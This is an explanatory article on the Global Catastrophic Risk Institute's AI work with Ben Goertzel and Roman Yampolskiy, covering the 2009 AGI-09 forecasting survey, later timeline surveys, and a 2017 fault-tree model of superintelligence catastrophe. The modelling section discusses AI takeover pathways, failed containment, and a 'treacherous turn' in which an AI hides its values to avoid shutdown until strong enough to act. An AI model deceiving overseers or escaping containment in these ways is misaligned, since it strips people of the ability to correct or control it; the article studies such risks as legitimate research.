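# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's work with Ben Goertzel, Roman Yampolskiy and the AGI research community

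## GCRI, the AGI research community and the people who linked them

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States that studies threats that could badly damage or end human civilisation, such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Part of its work on AI grew out of contacts with people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and with computer scientists who study the dangers of such systems.

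Ben Goertzel designs AGI systems and has organised much of the field around them. In 2009, he and Seth Baum, who later co-founded GCRI, surveyed AGI researchers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies how advanced AI could escape human control, joined GCRI's risk modelling work in 2015.

### Why a risk institute needed AI developers

Baum recalls in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for GCRI came out of a conversation he had with Anthony (Tony) Barrett at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional body for people who analyse risks of any kind. The two launched the institute in 2011, and GCRI describes its role as a bridge between scholarship and professional practice in government and industry. Baum (2015) explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he and Barrett had seen no existing institute able to apply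 rigorous risk analysis across all the catastrophic risks. In March 2015 Baum was GCRI's only full-time employee, and it had no office.

Risk analysts usually start from records of past events, such as road deaths or cancer cases, but there are no such records for AI catastrophe. "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before," Baum told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) describes how GCRI instead collected what people already knew about the technology, added the opinions of AI researchers, and arranged both in a structured model along with the uncertainty in each. This approach uses AI researchers' opinions as part of the evidence, so someone has to collect them.

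Baum also wanted the contact because, as he argued in the 2015 exchange, research is of little use unless its ideas reach people who can act on them. He concluded that anyone hoping to reduce AI risk should meet AI researchers and their funders, discuss what they could do about it, and listen to what they are unwilling or unable to do. GCRI calls this stakeholder engagement. At that point it had done most of its engagement on nuclear weapons, much of it with diplomats at the United Nations, and its engagement on AI was still mostly a plan.

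GCRI also had a gap in skills because it did no technical AI research. GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* still describes the institute's work as mainly on the social and governance side, with attention to the details of the technology. Outside computer scientists could supply some of those details.

### AGI as a research field

Narrow AI is AI built for a particular task, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go. Pei Wang's online guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised in February 2026), leaves AlphaGo off its list of representative AGI projects because AlphaGo was not clearly aimed at general intelligence.

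The "general" in AGI refers to the range of problems a system can handle and doesn't imply that it is smarter than a person. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but it needs the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) also requires a level of ability that an AGI could fall well short of. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, define ASI as AI whose capabilities are significantly greater than human ones across a wide range of domains.

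AGI researchers have never agreed on how much "general" should cover. Some take it to mean every problem a human can solve, which makes large language models look like the right path. Others take it to mean every computable problem, which leads to designs like AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. Wang notes that many people now equate AGI with large language models, and objects that this ignores the field's other approaches. Anyone who wants to poll AGI researchers or count their projects must first choose a definition.

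The field has its own institutions because mainstream AI researchers did not want to work on the subject. In Wang's account, most AI researchers gave up on general-purpose systems during the 1970s and 1980s and turned to specific problems. Calls to return to the original goal reappeared between about 2004 and 2007. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book called *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2001, and it came out in 2006. Around 40 researchers attended a workshop the same year. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and the researchers also set up a society. Baum and Goertzel ran their survey at the 2009 conference, AGI-09.

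This community started from different premises than GCRI. Wang reports that AGI researchers have discussed safety at their meetings since the beginning, but that most of them expect AGI to benefit humanity rather than destroy it. This is an insider's impression, not a poll, but it suggests that Baum was dealing with people who knew the technology, had thought about its dangers, and mostly found them less alarming than a catastrophe researcher would. Wang thinks the open safety problems call for faster AGI research.

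### The people

**Seth Baum**, GCRI's executive director, trained outside AI. In *Bio*, he lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. His current work focuses less on AGI developers. Baum (2026) describes a series of articles, begun in 2025, on democracy and global catastrophic risk, covering political corruption, citizen participation and how people organise to change policy. Other recent GCRI work includes a symposium on world peace in March 2026 and a report on militaries and catastrophic risk in August.

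In a July 2024 paper, Baum used a seven-part framework to assess whether large language models could take over the world, and found that the models of that time fell short on all seven parts. He followed it with commentaries in April 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. He now thinks an imminent takeover is unlikely, but calls the uncertainty worrying.

His thinking about influence has changed too. In 2015 he urged people to get close to decision-makers and see things from their side. In 2026 he wrote that experts like himself had cut ordinary citizens out of policy by advising officials directly, and he welcomed the public opposition to data centres that was hurting AI companies' business. He now puts much more weight on outside pressure, though he has not renounced talking to developers.

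**Anthony Barrett** was GCRI's director of research and co-author of most of its AI risk models. He became a senior advisor at GCRI when he joined the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as a senior technical advisor in its National Risk Management Center. GCRI's notice of the move is undated but appears among posts from the end of 2024. GCRI reported finishing that year with its smallest team ever.

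**Ben Goertzel** heads SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain-based AI platform. CIIRC's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from a Czech research institute, describes him as the main architect of OpenCog, a software system and an associated design for human-level general intelligence. According to The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast on which he has been a guest, he leads the foundations behind both projects as well as the AGI Society, which runs the yearly conference. Few people could have given a risk researcher a better introduction to the field. In March 2025 he was still central to the field, appearing in a discussion that the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) posted to promote that May's Beneficial AGI Summit in Istanbul.

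**Ted Goertzel**, Ben's father, is a sociologist who taught at Rutgers University in Camden, New Jersey. His part in this history is the 2009 survey. He is not listed as an author in GCRI's *Publications*, which runs to 2024.

**Roman Yampolskiy** is a tenured associate professor at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab. His early work dealt with confinement, which means restricting an AI system's access to the outside world to limit the harm it could do. He has since turned to the theoretical limits of control. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, argues that superintelligent AI may by its nature be all three, according to Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy*. His view is far from the optimism Wang describes, but he took part in the same field. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) includes a paper he contributed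 to the 2015 AGI conference in Berlin. He reached a far larger audience in 2025, when, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in July and on *The Diary of a CEO* in September, where he warned that AI could automate 99% of jobs by 2030.

### The ties in order

| Date | What happened | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel carry out the AGI-09 assessment | Joint research, before GCRI |
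| 2011 | Baum and Barrett launch GCRI; the AGI-09 assessment appears in a journal | Co-authorship, outside GCRI |
| 2015 | Barrett, Baum and Yampolskiy win a grant for GCRI and present their research at the Society for Risk Analysis | Joint grant |
| 2015 | Yampolskiy becomes a GCRI Research Associate | Formal affiliation |
| 2017 | Yampolskiy co-edits *The Technological Singularity*, with a chapter by Barrett and Baum | Editing |
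| December 2017 | Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy publish a model of a dispute between Goertzel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom | Co-authorship, with Goertzel as a subject |
| November 2018 | GCRI abolishes its associate posts | Probable end of the affiliation |
| 2019 | Baum, Yampolskiy and twelve others publish a paper on the long-term future of civilisation | Co-authorship |

The AGI-09 assessment is best seen as a forerunner of GCRI's work, although Baum ran the assessment and directs GCRI. Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, dates the research with the Goertzels to 2009 and 2010, and GCRI began only in 2011. The journal article came out in GCRI's first year, but GCRI leaves it off its list of publications, while Baum includes it among his personal work. Baum was a graduate student when he tried out expert elicitation (a structured way of asking specialists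 for probability estimates and their reasons) on AGI researchers, before GCRI existed.

The 2015 grant was GCRI's first formal link with Yampolskiy that can be firmly dated. On 1 July that year, the Future of Life Institute announced awards to 37 teams, totalling about $7 million and funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The sum recommended for GCRI's project was $100,000. In GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, Baum announced the award and named Barrett, Yampolskiy and himself as the project team.

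Yampolskiy's biographies give different dates for his time at GCRI. His profile on bepress, a host for academic pages, lists him as a GCRI Research Associate in 2015. In Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy*, written in the first person, he gives 2018 for the same post. He cannot have started in 2018, because he was on GCRI's project team in 2015 and the December 2017 paper by Baum and colleagues lists him under both GCRI and Louisville. The first-person profile also gets GCRI's name slightly wrong and differs from bepress by a year on another fellowship, so its dates are probably approximate. The title of Research Associate comes from Yampolskiy's profiles; GCRI's evidence establishes the affiliation but not the title.

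It is less clear when Yampolskiy's post ended. In a November newsletter, Baum wrote that GCRI had removed all its Associates and Junior Associates. The copy shows no year, but it is probably from 2018, because a notice beside it welcoming a new advisor refers readers to a summary of GCRI's 2018–2019 accomplishments and plans. If Yampolskiy still held his post, it presumably lapsed then.

Other people's biographies of him are out of date. The Lifeboat Foundation still lists him as a current Research Associate, in the same text that covers his 2025 interviews. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln calls him a "former research advisor for MIRI and associate of GCRI" (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does technical work on AI safety). "Former" could apply to one post or both. The Conversation has a similar biography without that word. GCRI's own people page does not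 include him. This evidence best fits an affiliation from 2015 to late 2018, with the 2019 paper as a collaboration between former colleagues.

Goertzel appears never to have held a GCRI post. His biographies mention SingularityNET, OpenCog, the AGI Society and a robotics company, but not GCRI, and he is absent from the institute's people page and publications. Neither he nor Yampolskiy wrote GCRI's two inventories of AGI projects, published in 2017 and 2020. After 2011, Goertzel's only documented role in GCRI's research is as someone it studied. By September 2016, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy were planning to model his disagreement with Bostrom from the standpoint of an observer unsure who was right.

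## The 2009 survey of AGI researchers with Ben and Ted Goertzel

In March 2009, about 100 people met in Arlington, Virginia, for AGI-09, the second conference on AGI. Goertzel (2009) reported in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* that most came from universities, while others worked at firms such as Google and AT&T, ran AI start-ups or did independent research. Baum and the two Goertzels questioned 21 of them about when AI would reach human level, how developers would get there and whether the result would harm people. They published a magazine summary in February 2010 and a journal article in January 2011.

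### How the survey worked

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the respondents by occupation. Eleven were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three led research at information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research at the time.

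Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) adapted the questionnaire for *How long until human-level AI?* mainly from a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked experts how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air, affect the climate. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating expert elicitation as a cheap replacement for the science itself.

Respondents dated four milestones:

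- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about eight or nine years old)
- passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass as human
- doing Nobel-quality scientific work
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. Someone who writes 2020 for 10% and 2075 for 90% thinks the milestone will probably be reached between those years, and a wider gap means more uncertainty. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a project that collects evidence on AI timelines, treats the best guess as the 50% point, although one respondent seems to have meant something else by it.

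The respondents then estimated the milestone dates again, this time assuming massive extra funding. Other questions covered the design of the first AGI, whether it would have a body, whether it would need quantum computing, and whether an emulated brain would be conscious. Each respondent also received individual follow-up questions, so the survey collected reasons as well as numbers.

### Dates and the order of the milestones

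The median dates for AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives 50% dates of 2030 for the third-grade test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives 2045 for superhuman AI.

Many respondents did not expect the steady climb from schoolchild to genius that those medians suggest. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post that borrowed the magazine article's title, tallied the answers in the article's chart. By its count, 15 of the 21 respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and a third expected Nobel-quality science as early as the 2020s. Eleven expected superhuman AI by the 2040s, and nine answered "never". If one of those eleven had answered "never" instead, the median for superhuman AI would have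 moved past the 2040s.

The respondents agreed only on one part of the order: superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones. Some thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human has to hide whatever it does better than people and fake human irrationality and distraction. Another thought AI might pass the third-grade test first, since better language processing could be enough to pass the exam without a child's intelligence.

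One respondent identified himself in a blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He found it odd that slightly more respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test within 10 to 20 years (42%) than to reach third-grade ability (38%). He suspected that their answers were influenced by ELIZA, a 1960s program that fooled some users into thinking a doctor was writing to them.

### Funding and design

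Respondents considered a scenario in which AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most changed their estimates of when AGI would arrive by only a few years. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and that money could not produce these on demand. Several expected so much funding to slow the field by turning scholars into administrators. Others cited the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded but relied on a single approach, and recommended modest grants to many groups.

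Goertzel and colleagues thought these views were probably sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from extra money. That is a fair point, but many respondents also feared that funders would choose badly, and a researcher outside the mainstream might well expect the money from a crash programme to go to someone else. Not all of them dismissed money, either. The respondent with the blog thought $100 billion was excessive, but believed $2 to $4 billion, well spent over ten years, would almost certainly produce human-level AGI.

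A typo weakens the result further. According to AI Impacts, some forms gave the sum as $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so respondents were not all answering the same question.

A strong majority of respondents favoured integrative systems, which combine several methods, over any single technique. The single techniques listed in the questionnaire included neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning and hand-coded knowledge. Probability theory was the most popular of these, but its support was modest. The majority therefore preferred the kind of system that Goertzel, the conference chair, was already building with OpenCog.

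### Who builds the first AGI

Respondents also estimated the probability that the outcome would be negative for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a company seeking profit. Four people put it above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for every developer, so most thought the risk depended on who built the AGI, though they disagreed about which developer was worst. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people controlling it. GCRI later sorted AGI projects by type of institution.

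The question did not separate a bad outcome from a catastrophic one, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. Müller and Bostrom did separate the two when they polled attendees of the 2012 AGI conferences in Oxford. On average, attendees gave a 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors, and a 28% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 20%. Wang's impression that most AGI researchers expect benefits can still be right, since the Oxford group put slightly more than half of its probability on good outcomes.

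### The case for and against asking these people

The authors argued that the AGI-09 attendees were the experts most involved in building human-level AI. They acknowledged that the attendees' forecasts might prove wrong, but thought they deserved careful attention because the attendees had so much relevant knowledge. Someone who has tried to build a general system probably knows more about the obstacles than someone who works on machine translation.

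People join a field partly because they expect it to succeed, which AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives as one reason to expect optimism from AGI researchers. The overview, which covers 20 polls and was last updated in 2024, adds that people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. Toby Walsh made a similar point about Müller and Bostrom's poll in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and surveyed experts outside AGI to test it. The 200 AI experts in his sample gave a median of 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The non-experts gave a median of 2039, almost the same as the AGI-09 respondents' date for the Turing test.

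That match is consistent with *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The AGI-09 respondents' median estimate for the Turing test was longer, at 31 years.

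The sample had other problems. The 21 respondents made up about a fifth of the conference, and Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown. The magazine article calls the respondents "leading specialists", but six were still students. Goertzel chaired the conference and admitted that his opinion of it was "rather subjective". The survey was not anonymous, so respondents were telling an organiser of their field whether it would succeed. This may have encouraged some hopeful answers, although nine people still ruled out superhuman AI.

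The wording was also ambiguous. A Turing test can mean a few minutes of small talk or a long interrogation by a specialist, and passing them would require very different machines. When respondents asked which to assume, the authors told them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one through tricks. Respondents who didn't ask may have had either kind in mind, which makes the Turing-test medians, the survey's most quoted result, hard to interpret.

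### The dispute over the AI@50 poll

The magazine article ended by comparing its results with two earlier polls. One was taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years of AI research. Asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of those voting chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". After giving these figures, the authors wrote that the three polls agreed "in broad terms" and that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI around mid-century.

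In March 2010 a blogger called this conclusion "simply without merit" in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?*. If 82% of the AI@50 voters thought human-level AI was impossible or more than 50 years away, they disagreed with the AGI-09 respondents. Live Forever Club's *Apocalyptic AI* links the blog to Robert Geraci, a professor of religion and technology who wrote a book of the same name.

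The objection is mostly right. In the vote counts that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, only 23 of 123 people at AI@50 (19%) expected full simulation of intelligence within 50 years, whereas 71% of AGI-09 respondents expected a Turing-test pass by the 2040s. The two groups were far apart, though part of the gap comes from the questions, since simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation. The AI@50 voters were also more hopeful on a related question, where about half thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

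The other poll gives the authors little independent support. Bruce Klein ran it online in 2007 and received 888 responses. Most respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years. At the time, Klein worked at Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, which later sponsored AGI-09.

### Later and larger surveys

Later researchers surveyed many more people but changed the question. The table gives median dates from Müller and Bostrom for the 2012 and 2013 groups and from AI Impacts for the rest.

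| Respondents | Number | What they dated | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | The same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
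| Machine learning authors, 2015 | 352 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 | not given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,714 | The same | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The 2012 and 2013 rows give the clearest measure of the AGI community's optimism, because both groups answered the same questionnaire. The AGI researchers' 50% date was ten years earlier than the other group's. In the 2023 survey, mainstream researchers gave a date only seven years later than the AGI-09 median, and for a much harder achievement. The median in the same series of surveys had been 2060 just a year before.

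The larger 2015 survey was still sensitive to wording. Respondents who were asked about the automation of particular occupations gave a median date about 50 years later than those asked directly about human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection and framing among the continuing weaknesses of expert surveys.

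The newest panels forecast events that are more clearly defined and easier to check than passing the Turing test, as in the AGI-09 survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

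### How the forecasts have fared

In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a Llama model from Meta had passed a Turing test, according to The Week's *The god in the machine*. That was 15 years earlier than the AGI-09 respondents' median estimate. However, the judges had only five minutes per conversation, and the 2009 survey had steered respondents away from that version of the test.

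AI has also passed the third-grade milestone, which the median respondent expected in 2030. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, far beyond primary-school work. The respondent who expected language processing to get a program through the exam was right about the technology, however intelligent one considers such programs to be.

The median AGI-09 estimate for Nobel-quality science was 2045. In 2025, experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Even 30% is a fair chance of success five years before the AGI-09 median. Few scientific results rank higher than such a proof, but it is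 an imperfect test of Nobel-quality science because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a proof requires no laboratory.

Superhuman AI does not exist yet, and recent forecasts for a related milestone are earlier than the AGI-09 median of 2045. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were as self-selected as the AGI-09 attendees, yet their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, so enthusiasm for a subject doesn't always make someone bad at forecasting it.

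The respondents' view of funding has held up less well. Companies have since spent heavily on AI, with much of the money going to computing power. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) notes that Meta alone has spent billions of dollars on hardware for giant AI systems. Progress has been fast, although nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the money. The respondents were partly right about small teams, since eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. But turning that design into the current systems took enormous sums concentrated on one approach, the kind of spending the respondents had warned against.

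Their preference for integrative designs is harder to judge. The systems that have come furthest are built around a large neural network, which the questionnaire listed as one of the narrow options. But developers now connect these networks to search engines, software tools and stores of notes, so a working AI agent does combine several parts. Some researchers still doubt the core design. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in October 2024 that transformers could not lead to human-level intelligence, according to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*. Results in the two years since have made that position harder to defend.

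## Risk modelling with Roman Yampolskiy

GCRI's main research paper with Yampolskiy quantitatively analysed a public dispute about ASI between Ben Goertzel and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the influential book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both men had studied the subject for years, and Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy wanted to work out what an observer who took both seriously should believe about the risk.

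### Six conditions for catastrophe

The calculation uses ASI-PATH, a model from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to study accidents, including those at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, with its possible causes underneath. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

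The accident in ASI-PATH is a particular kind of catastrophe. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global disaster. Six conditions must all hold:

| Probability | Condition |
|---|---|
| P1 | Superintelligence is possible by this route |
| P2 | People build a seed AI and it starts improving itself |
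| P3 | Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage |
| P4 | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| P5 | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| P6 | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely |

Barrett and Baum divided some of these conditions into more detailed causes. Where they didn't know which gate to use, they drew one marked "AND/OR?". For example, it is unclear whether developers must work on an AI's goals both before and during its self-improvement, or whether one of the two would be enough.

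Yampolskiy commented on a draft of the model but did not co-write it. Barrett and Baum took many of their options for reducing the risk from a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala. They also used an idea from Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), which proposed that people could shape an AI's goals by interacting with it as it grows, somewhat as parents do with children. Barrett and Baum treat this as one of two main approaches to safe goals. The other is to prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals will stay safe.

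Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Baum and colleagues added them in the 2017 paper. Since all six conditions must hold, they multiplied:

P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. The risk would also be low if any one condition were very unlikely.

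Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the conditions are independent, or if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The 2017 paper specifies neither. Developers who are careless about containment may well be careless about goals too. The failures would then tend to occur together, and multiplying separate estimates would understate the risk.

The model also leaves out disasters that don't involve a self-improving superintelligence, such as people misusing a weaker AI. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control of the world to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe. Without that assumption, only the first three conditions are needed for a catastrophe, so the same numbers would give a higher risk.

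### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

Much of Bostrom's case rests on two theses from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. A superintelligence could therefore want something worthless to people and still compete with them for resources.

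Goertzel (2015) agreed with much of this in *Superintelligence*, a long review that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He thought that superintelligence was very likely possible, that self-improving machines were a likely route to it, and that such machines would probably drift from their original goals. But he disagreed that this would probably end the human race. In his view, Bostrom showed that terrible outcomes were possible and then wrote as if they were likely. Goertzel argued that a mind people have built and taught isn't a random pick from all possible minds, so the range of goals a mind could have in principle is a poor guide to the goals it will have.

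Baum and colleagues took three questions from this debate and matched them to P3, P4 and P5.

P3 depends partly on whether humans can evaluate an AI's values while they can still stop it. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise reprogram it or shut it down, and then strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel expects an AI below human intelligence to reveal its real values. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argued that keeping up a web of lies is complicated, so a system with little spare computing power will find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them. Baum and colleagues named this view the "sordid stumble". Goertzel accepted in 2015 that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn, and suggested experimenting with less intelligent AIs to find the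 conditions that produce one.

P4 depends on whether humans can give an AI desirable values. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. Goertzel drew on Sotala's reply that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but that AI is getting better at learning complex things. Baum and colleagues added that almost every person has broadly acceptable values but almost nobody could take over the world, so it may be easier for an AI to acquire good values than the ability to take over the world. They admitted that this might not apply to minds very different from human ones.

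P5 depends on whether an AI could form desirable values by itself. Bostrom thinks an AI would protect its existing goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Baum and colleagues contrast this with Goertzel's idea of "ultimate value convergence", that nearly all superintelligent minds will arrive at the same values, centred on joy, growth and choice.

This is the weakest part of their account of Goertzel. In the IEET essay he mentions convergence only in passing, as an intuition his main argument does not depend on, and he warns that the universal values might permit things people now find abhorrent. His main argument, as he summarised it in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, is that an AGI that people teach through experience will probably come to hold human values sincerely. If it then improves itself step by step, it will end up roughly where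 humans would if they upgraded their own minds. This argument is about an AI that starts with good values, whereas P5 concerns an AI whose makers failed to give it any.

### The numbers

Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 because the three questions were not relevant to them. For each of the other conditions, they estimated the probability implied by each man's position, then weighted the two positions by how convincing they found the arguments. The last column shows the sum of the weighted probabilities.

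| | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4, humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5, AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Multiplying the combined figures gives a risk of about 25%. Bostrom's positions alone give 51% and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Weighting the two men equally on every question gives 26%. The authors' own weights give almost the same result because they favour Goertzel on P3 and P4, which lowers the risk, and Bostrom on P5, which raises it by a similar amount.

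The fivefold gap between the two men comes mostly from P4 and P5. Bostrom's figure is 2.25 times Goertzel's for P4 and 1.9 times for P5, but only 1.2 times for P3. On these numbers, settling whether a treacherous turn is likely would matter much less than finding out how hard it is to teach an AI human values. But the authors had decided in advance that the treacherous turn should make only a small difference to P3, since containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves.

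The estimate also depends on how the two men's views are combined. An observer who thinks one of them is right about everything, but has no idea which, should average 51% and 10% to get about 31%. Mixing the views question by question gives 26%, because it allows for Bostrom being right on one question and Goertzel on another. That method seems better here, since the authors sided with different men on different questions.

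Some of their reasons are now out of date. They gave the sordid stumble a weight of 90% partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was nowhere near able to deceive people with elaborate lies. Language models have since passed a five-minute Turing test. Hiding its values from its developers for months would be harder for an AI than fooling a stranger for five minutes, but AI is much closer to being able to do so than it was in 2017.

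### Confinement as a trade-off

Baum and colleagues then used the model to examine how strongly to confine an AI. Stronger confinement should lower P3 but could raise P4, because an AI with less human contact has fewer chances to learn what people value. The best level of confinement therefore depends on how much each probability changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that stricter confinement cuts P3 from 0.51 to 0.40. If P4 rises only from 0.55 to 0.60, the overall risk falls from 25% to about 22%. If P4 rises to 0.80, the overall risk rises to about 29%. Stricter confinement lowers the overall risk as long as it reduces P3 by a larger factor than it increases P4.

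The authors did not estimate how confinement changes either probability, so they could not recommend how strong it should be. They suggested that strong confinement might be the better choice if the AI could still learn human values well under it. The trade-off is the paper's most useful result because it doesn't depend on any of the numbers in the table. It also shows that one decision can move P3 and P4 in opposite directions, so estimating them separately is risky.

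The paper presents Bostrom as a supporter of strong confinement and Goertzel as a critic. The evidence for Goertzel's position is fairly clear, since he and Pitt argued that an AGI would be less likely to go astray the more it engaged with people. The evidence for Bostrom's is thinner, because the passage is about isolating the scientists on an international project, not confining the AI. Bostrom's sentence, as Goertzel quotes it, also begins with "Perhaps", which the 2017 paper leaves out.

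### Whose estimates are they?

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy chose every number themselves. They tried to be faithful to Bostrom's and Goertzel's published arguments, which contain no such probabilities. They thank Goertzel for commenting on a draft but do not mention any comments from Bostrom. Nothing in the paper indicates that either man accepted the figures.

Goertzel had good reason to reject the probabilities that Baum and his co-authors attributed to him. In his 2015 review he wrote that Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had "no rational basis to estimate the odds" of massively destructive AGI. He said only that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high". In 2009 Baum had asked 21 AGI researchers for their probabilities directly. In 2017 he and his co-authors were in touch with Goertzel, but they estimated his probabilities themselves and left formal surveys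 of experts to future research.

The paper says its estimates were made "with little effort" and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. It says there is no justification for setting P2 to 1, and that the true value is probably far lower because people might never build a seed AI. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, in which case the risk could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

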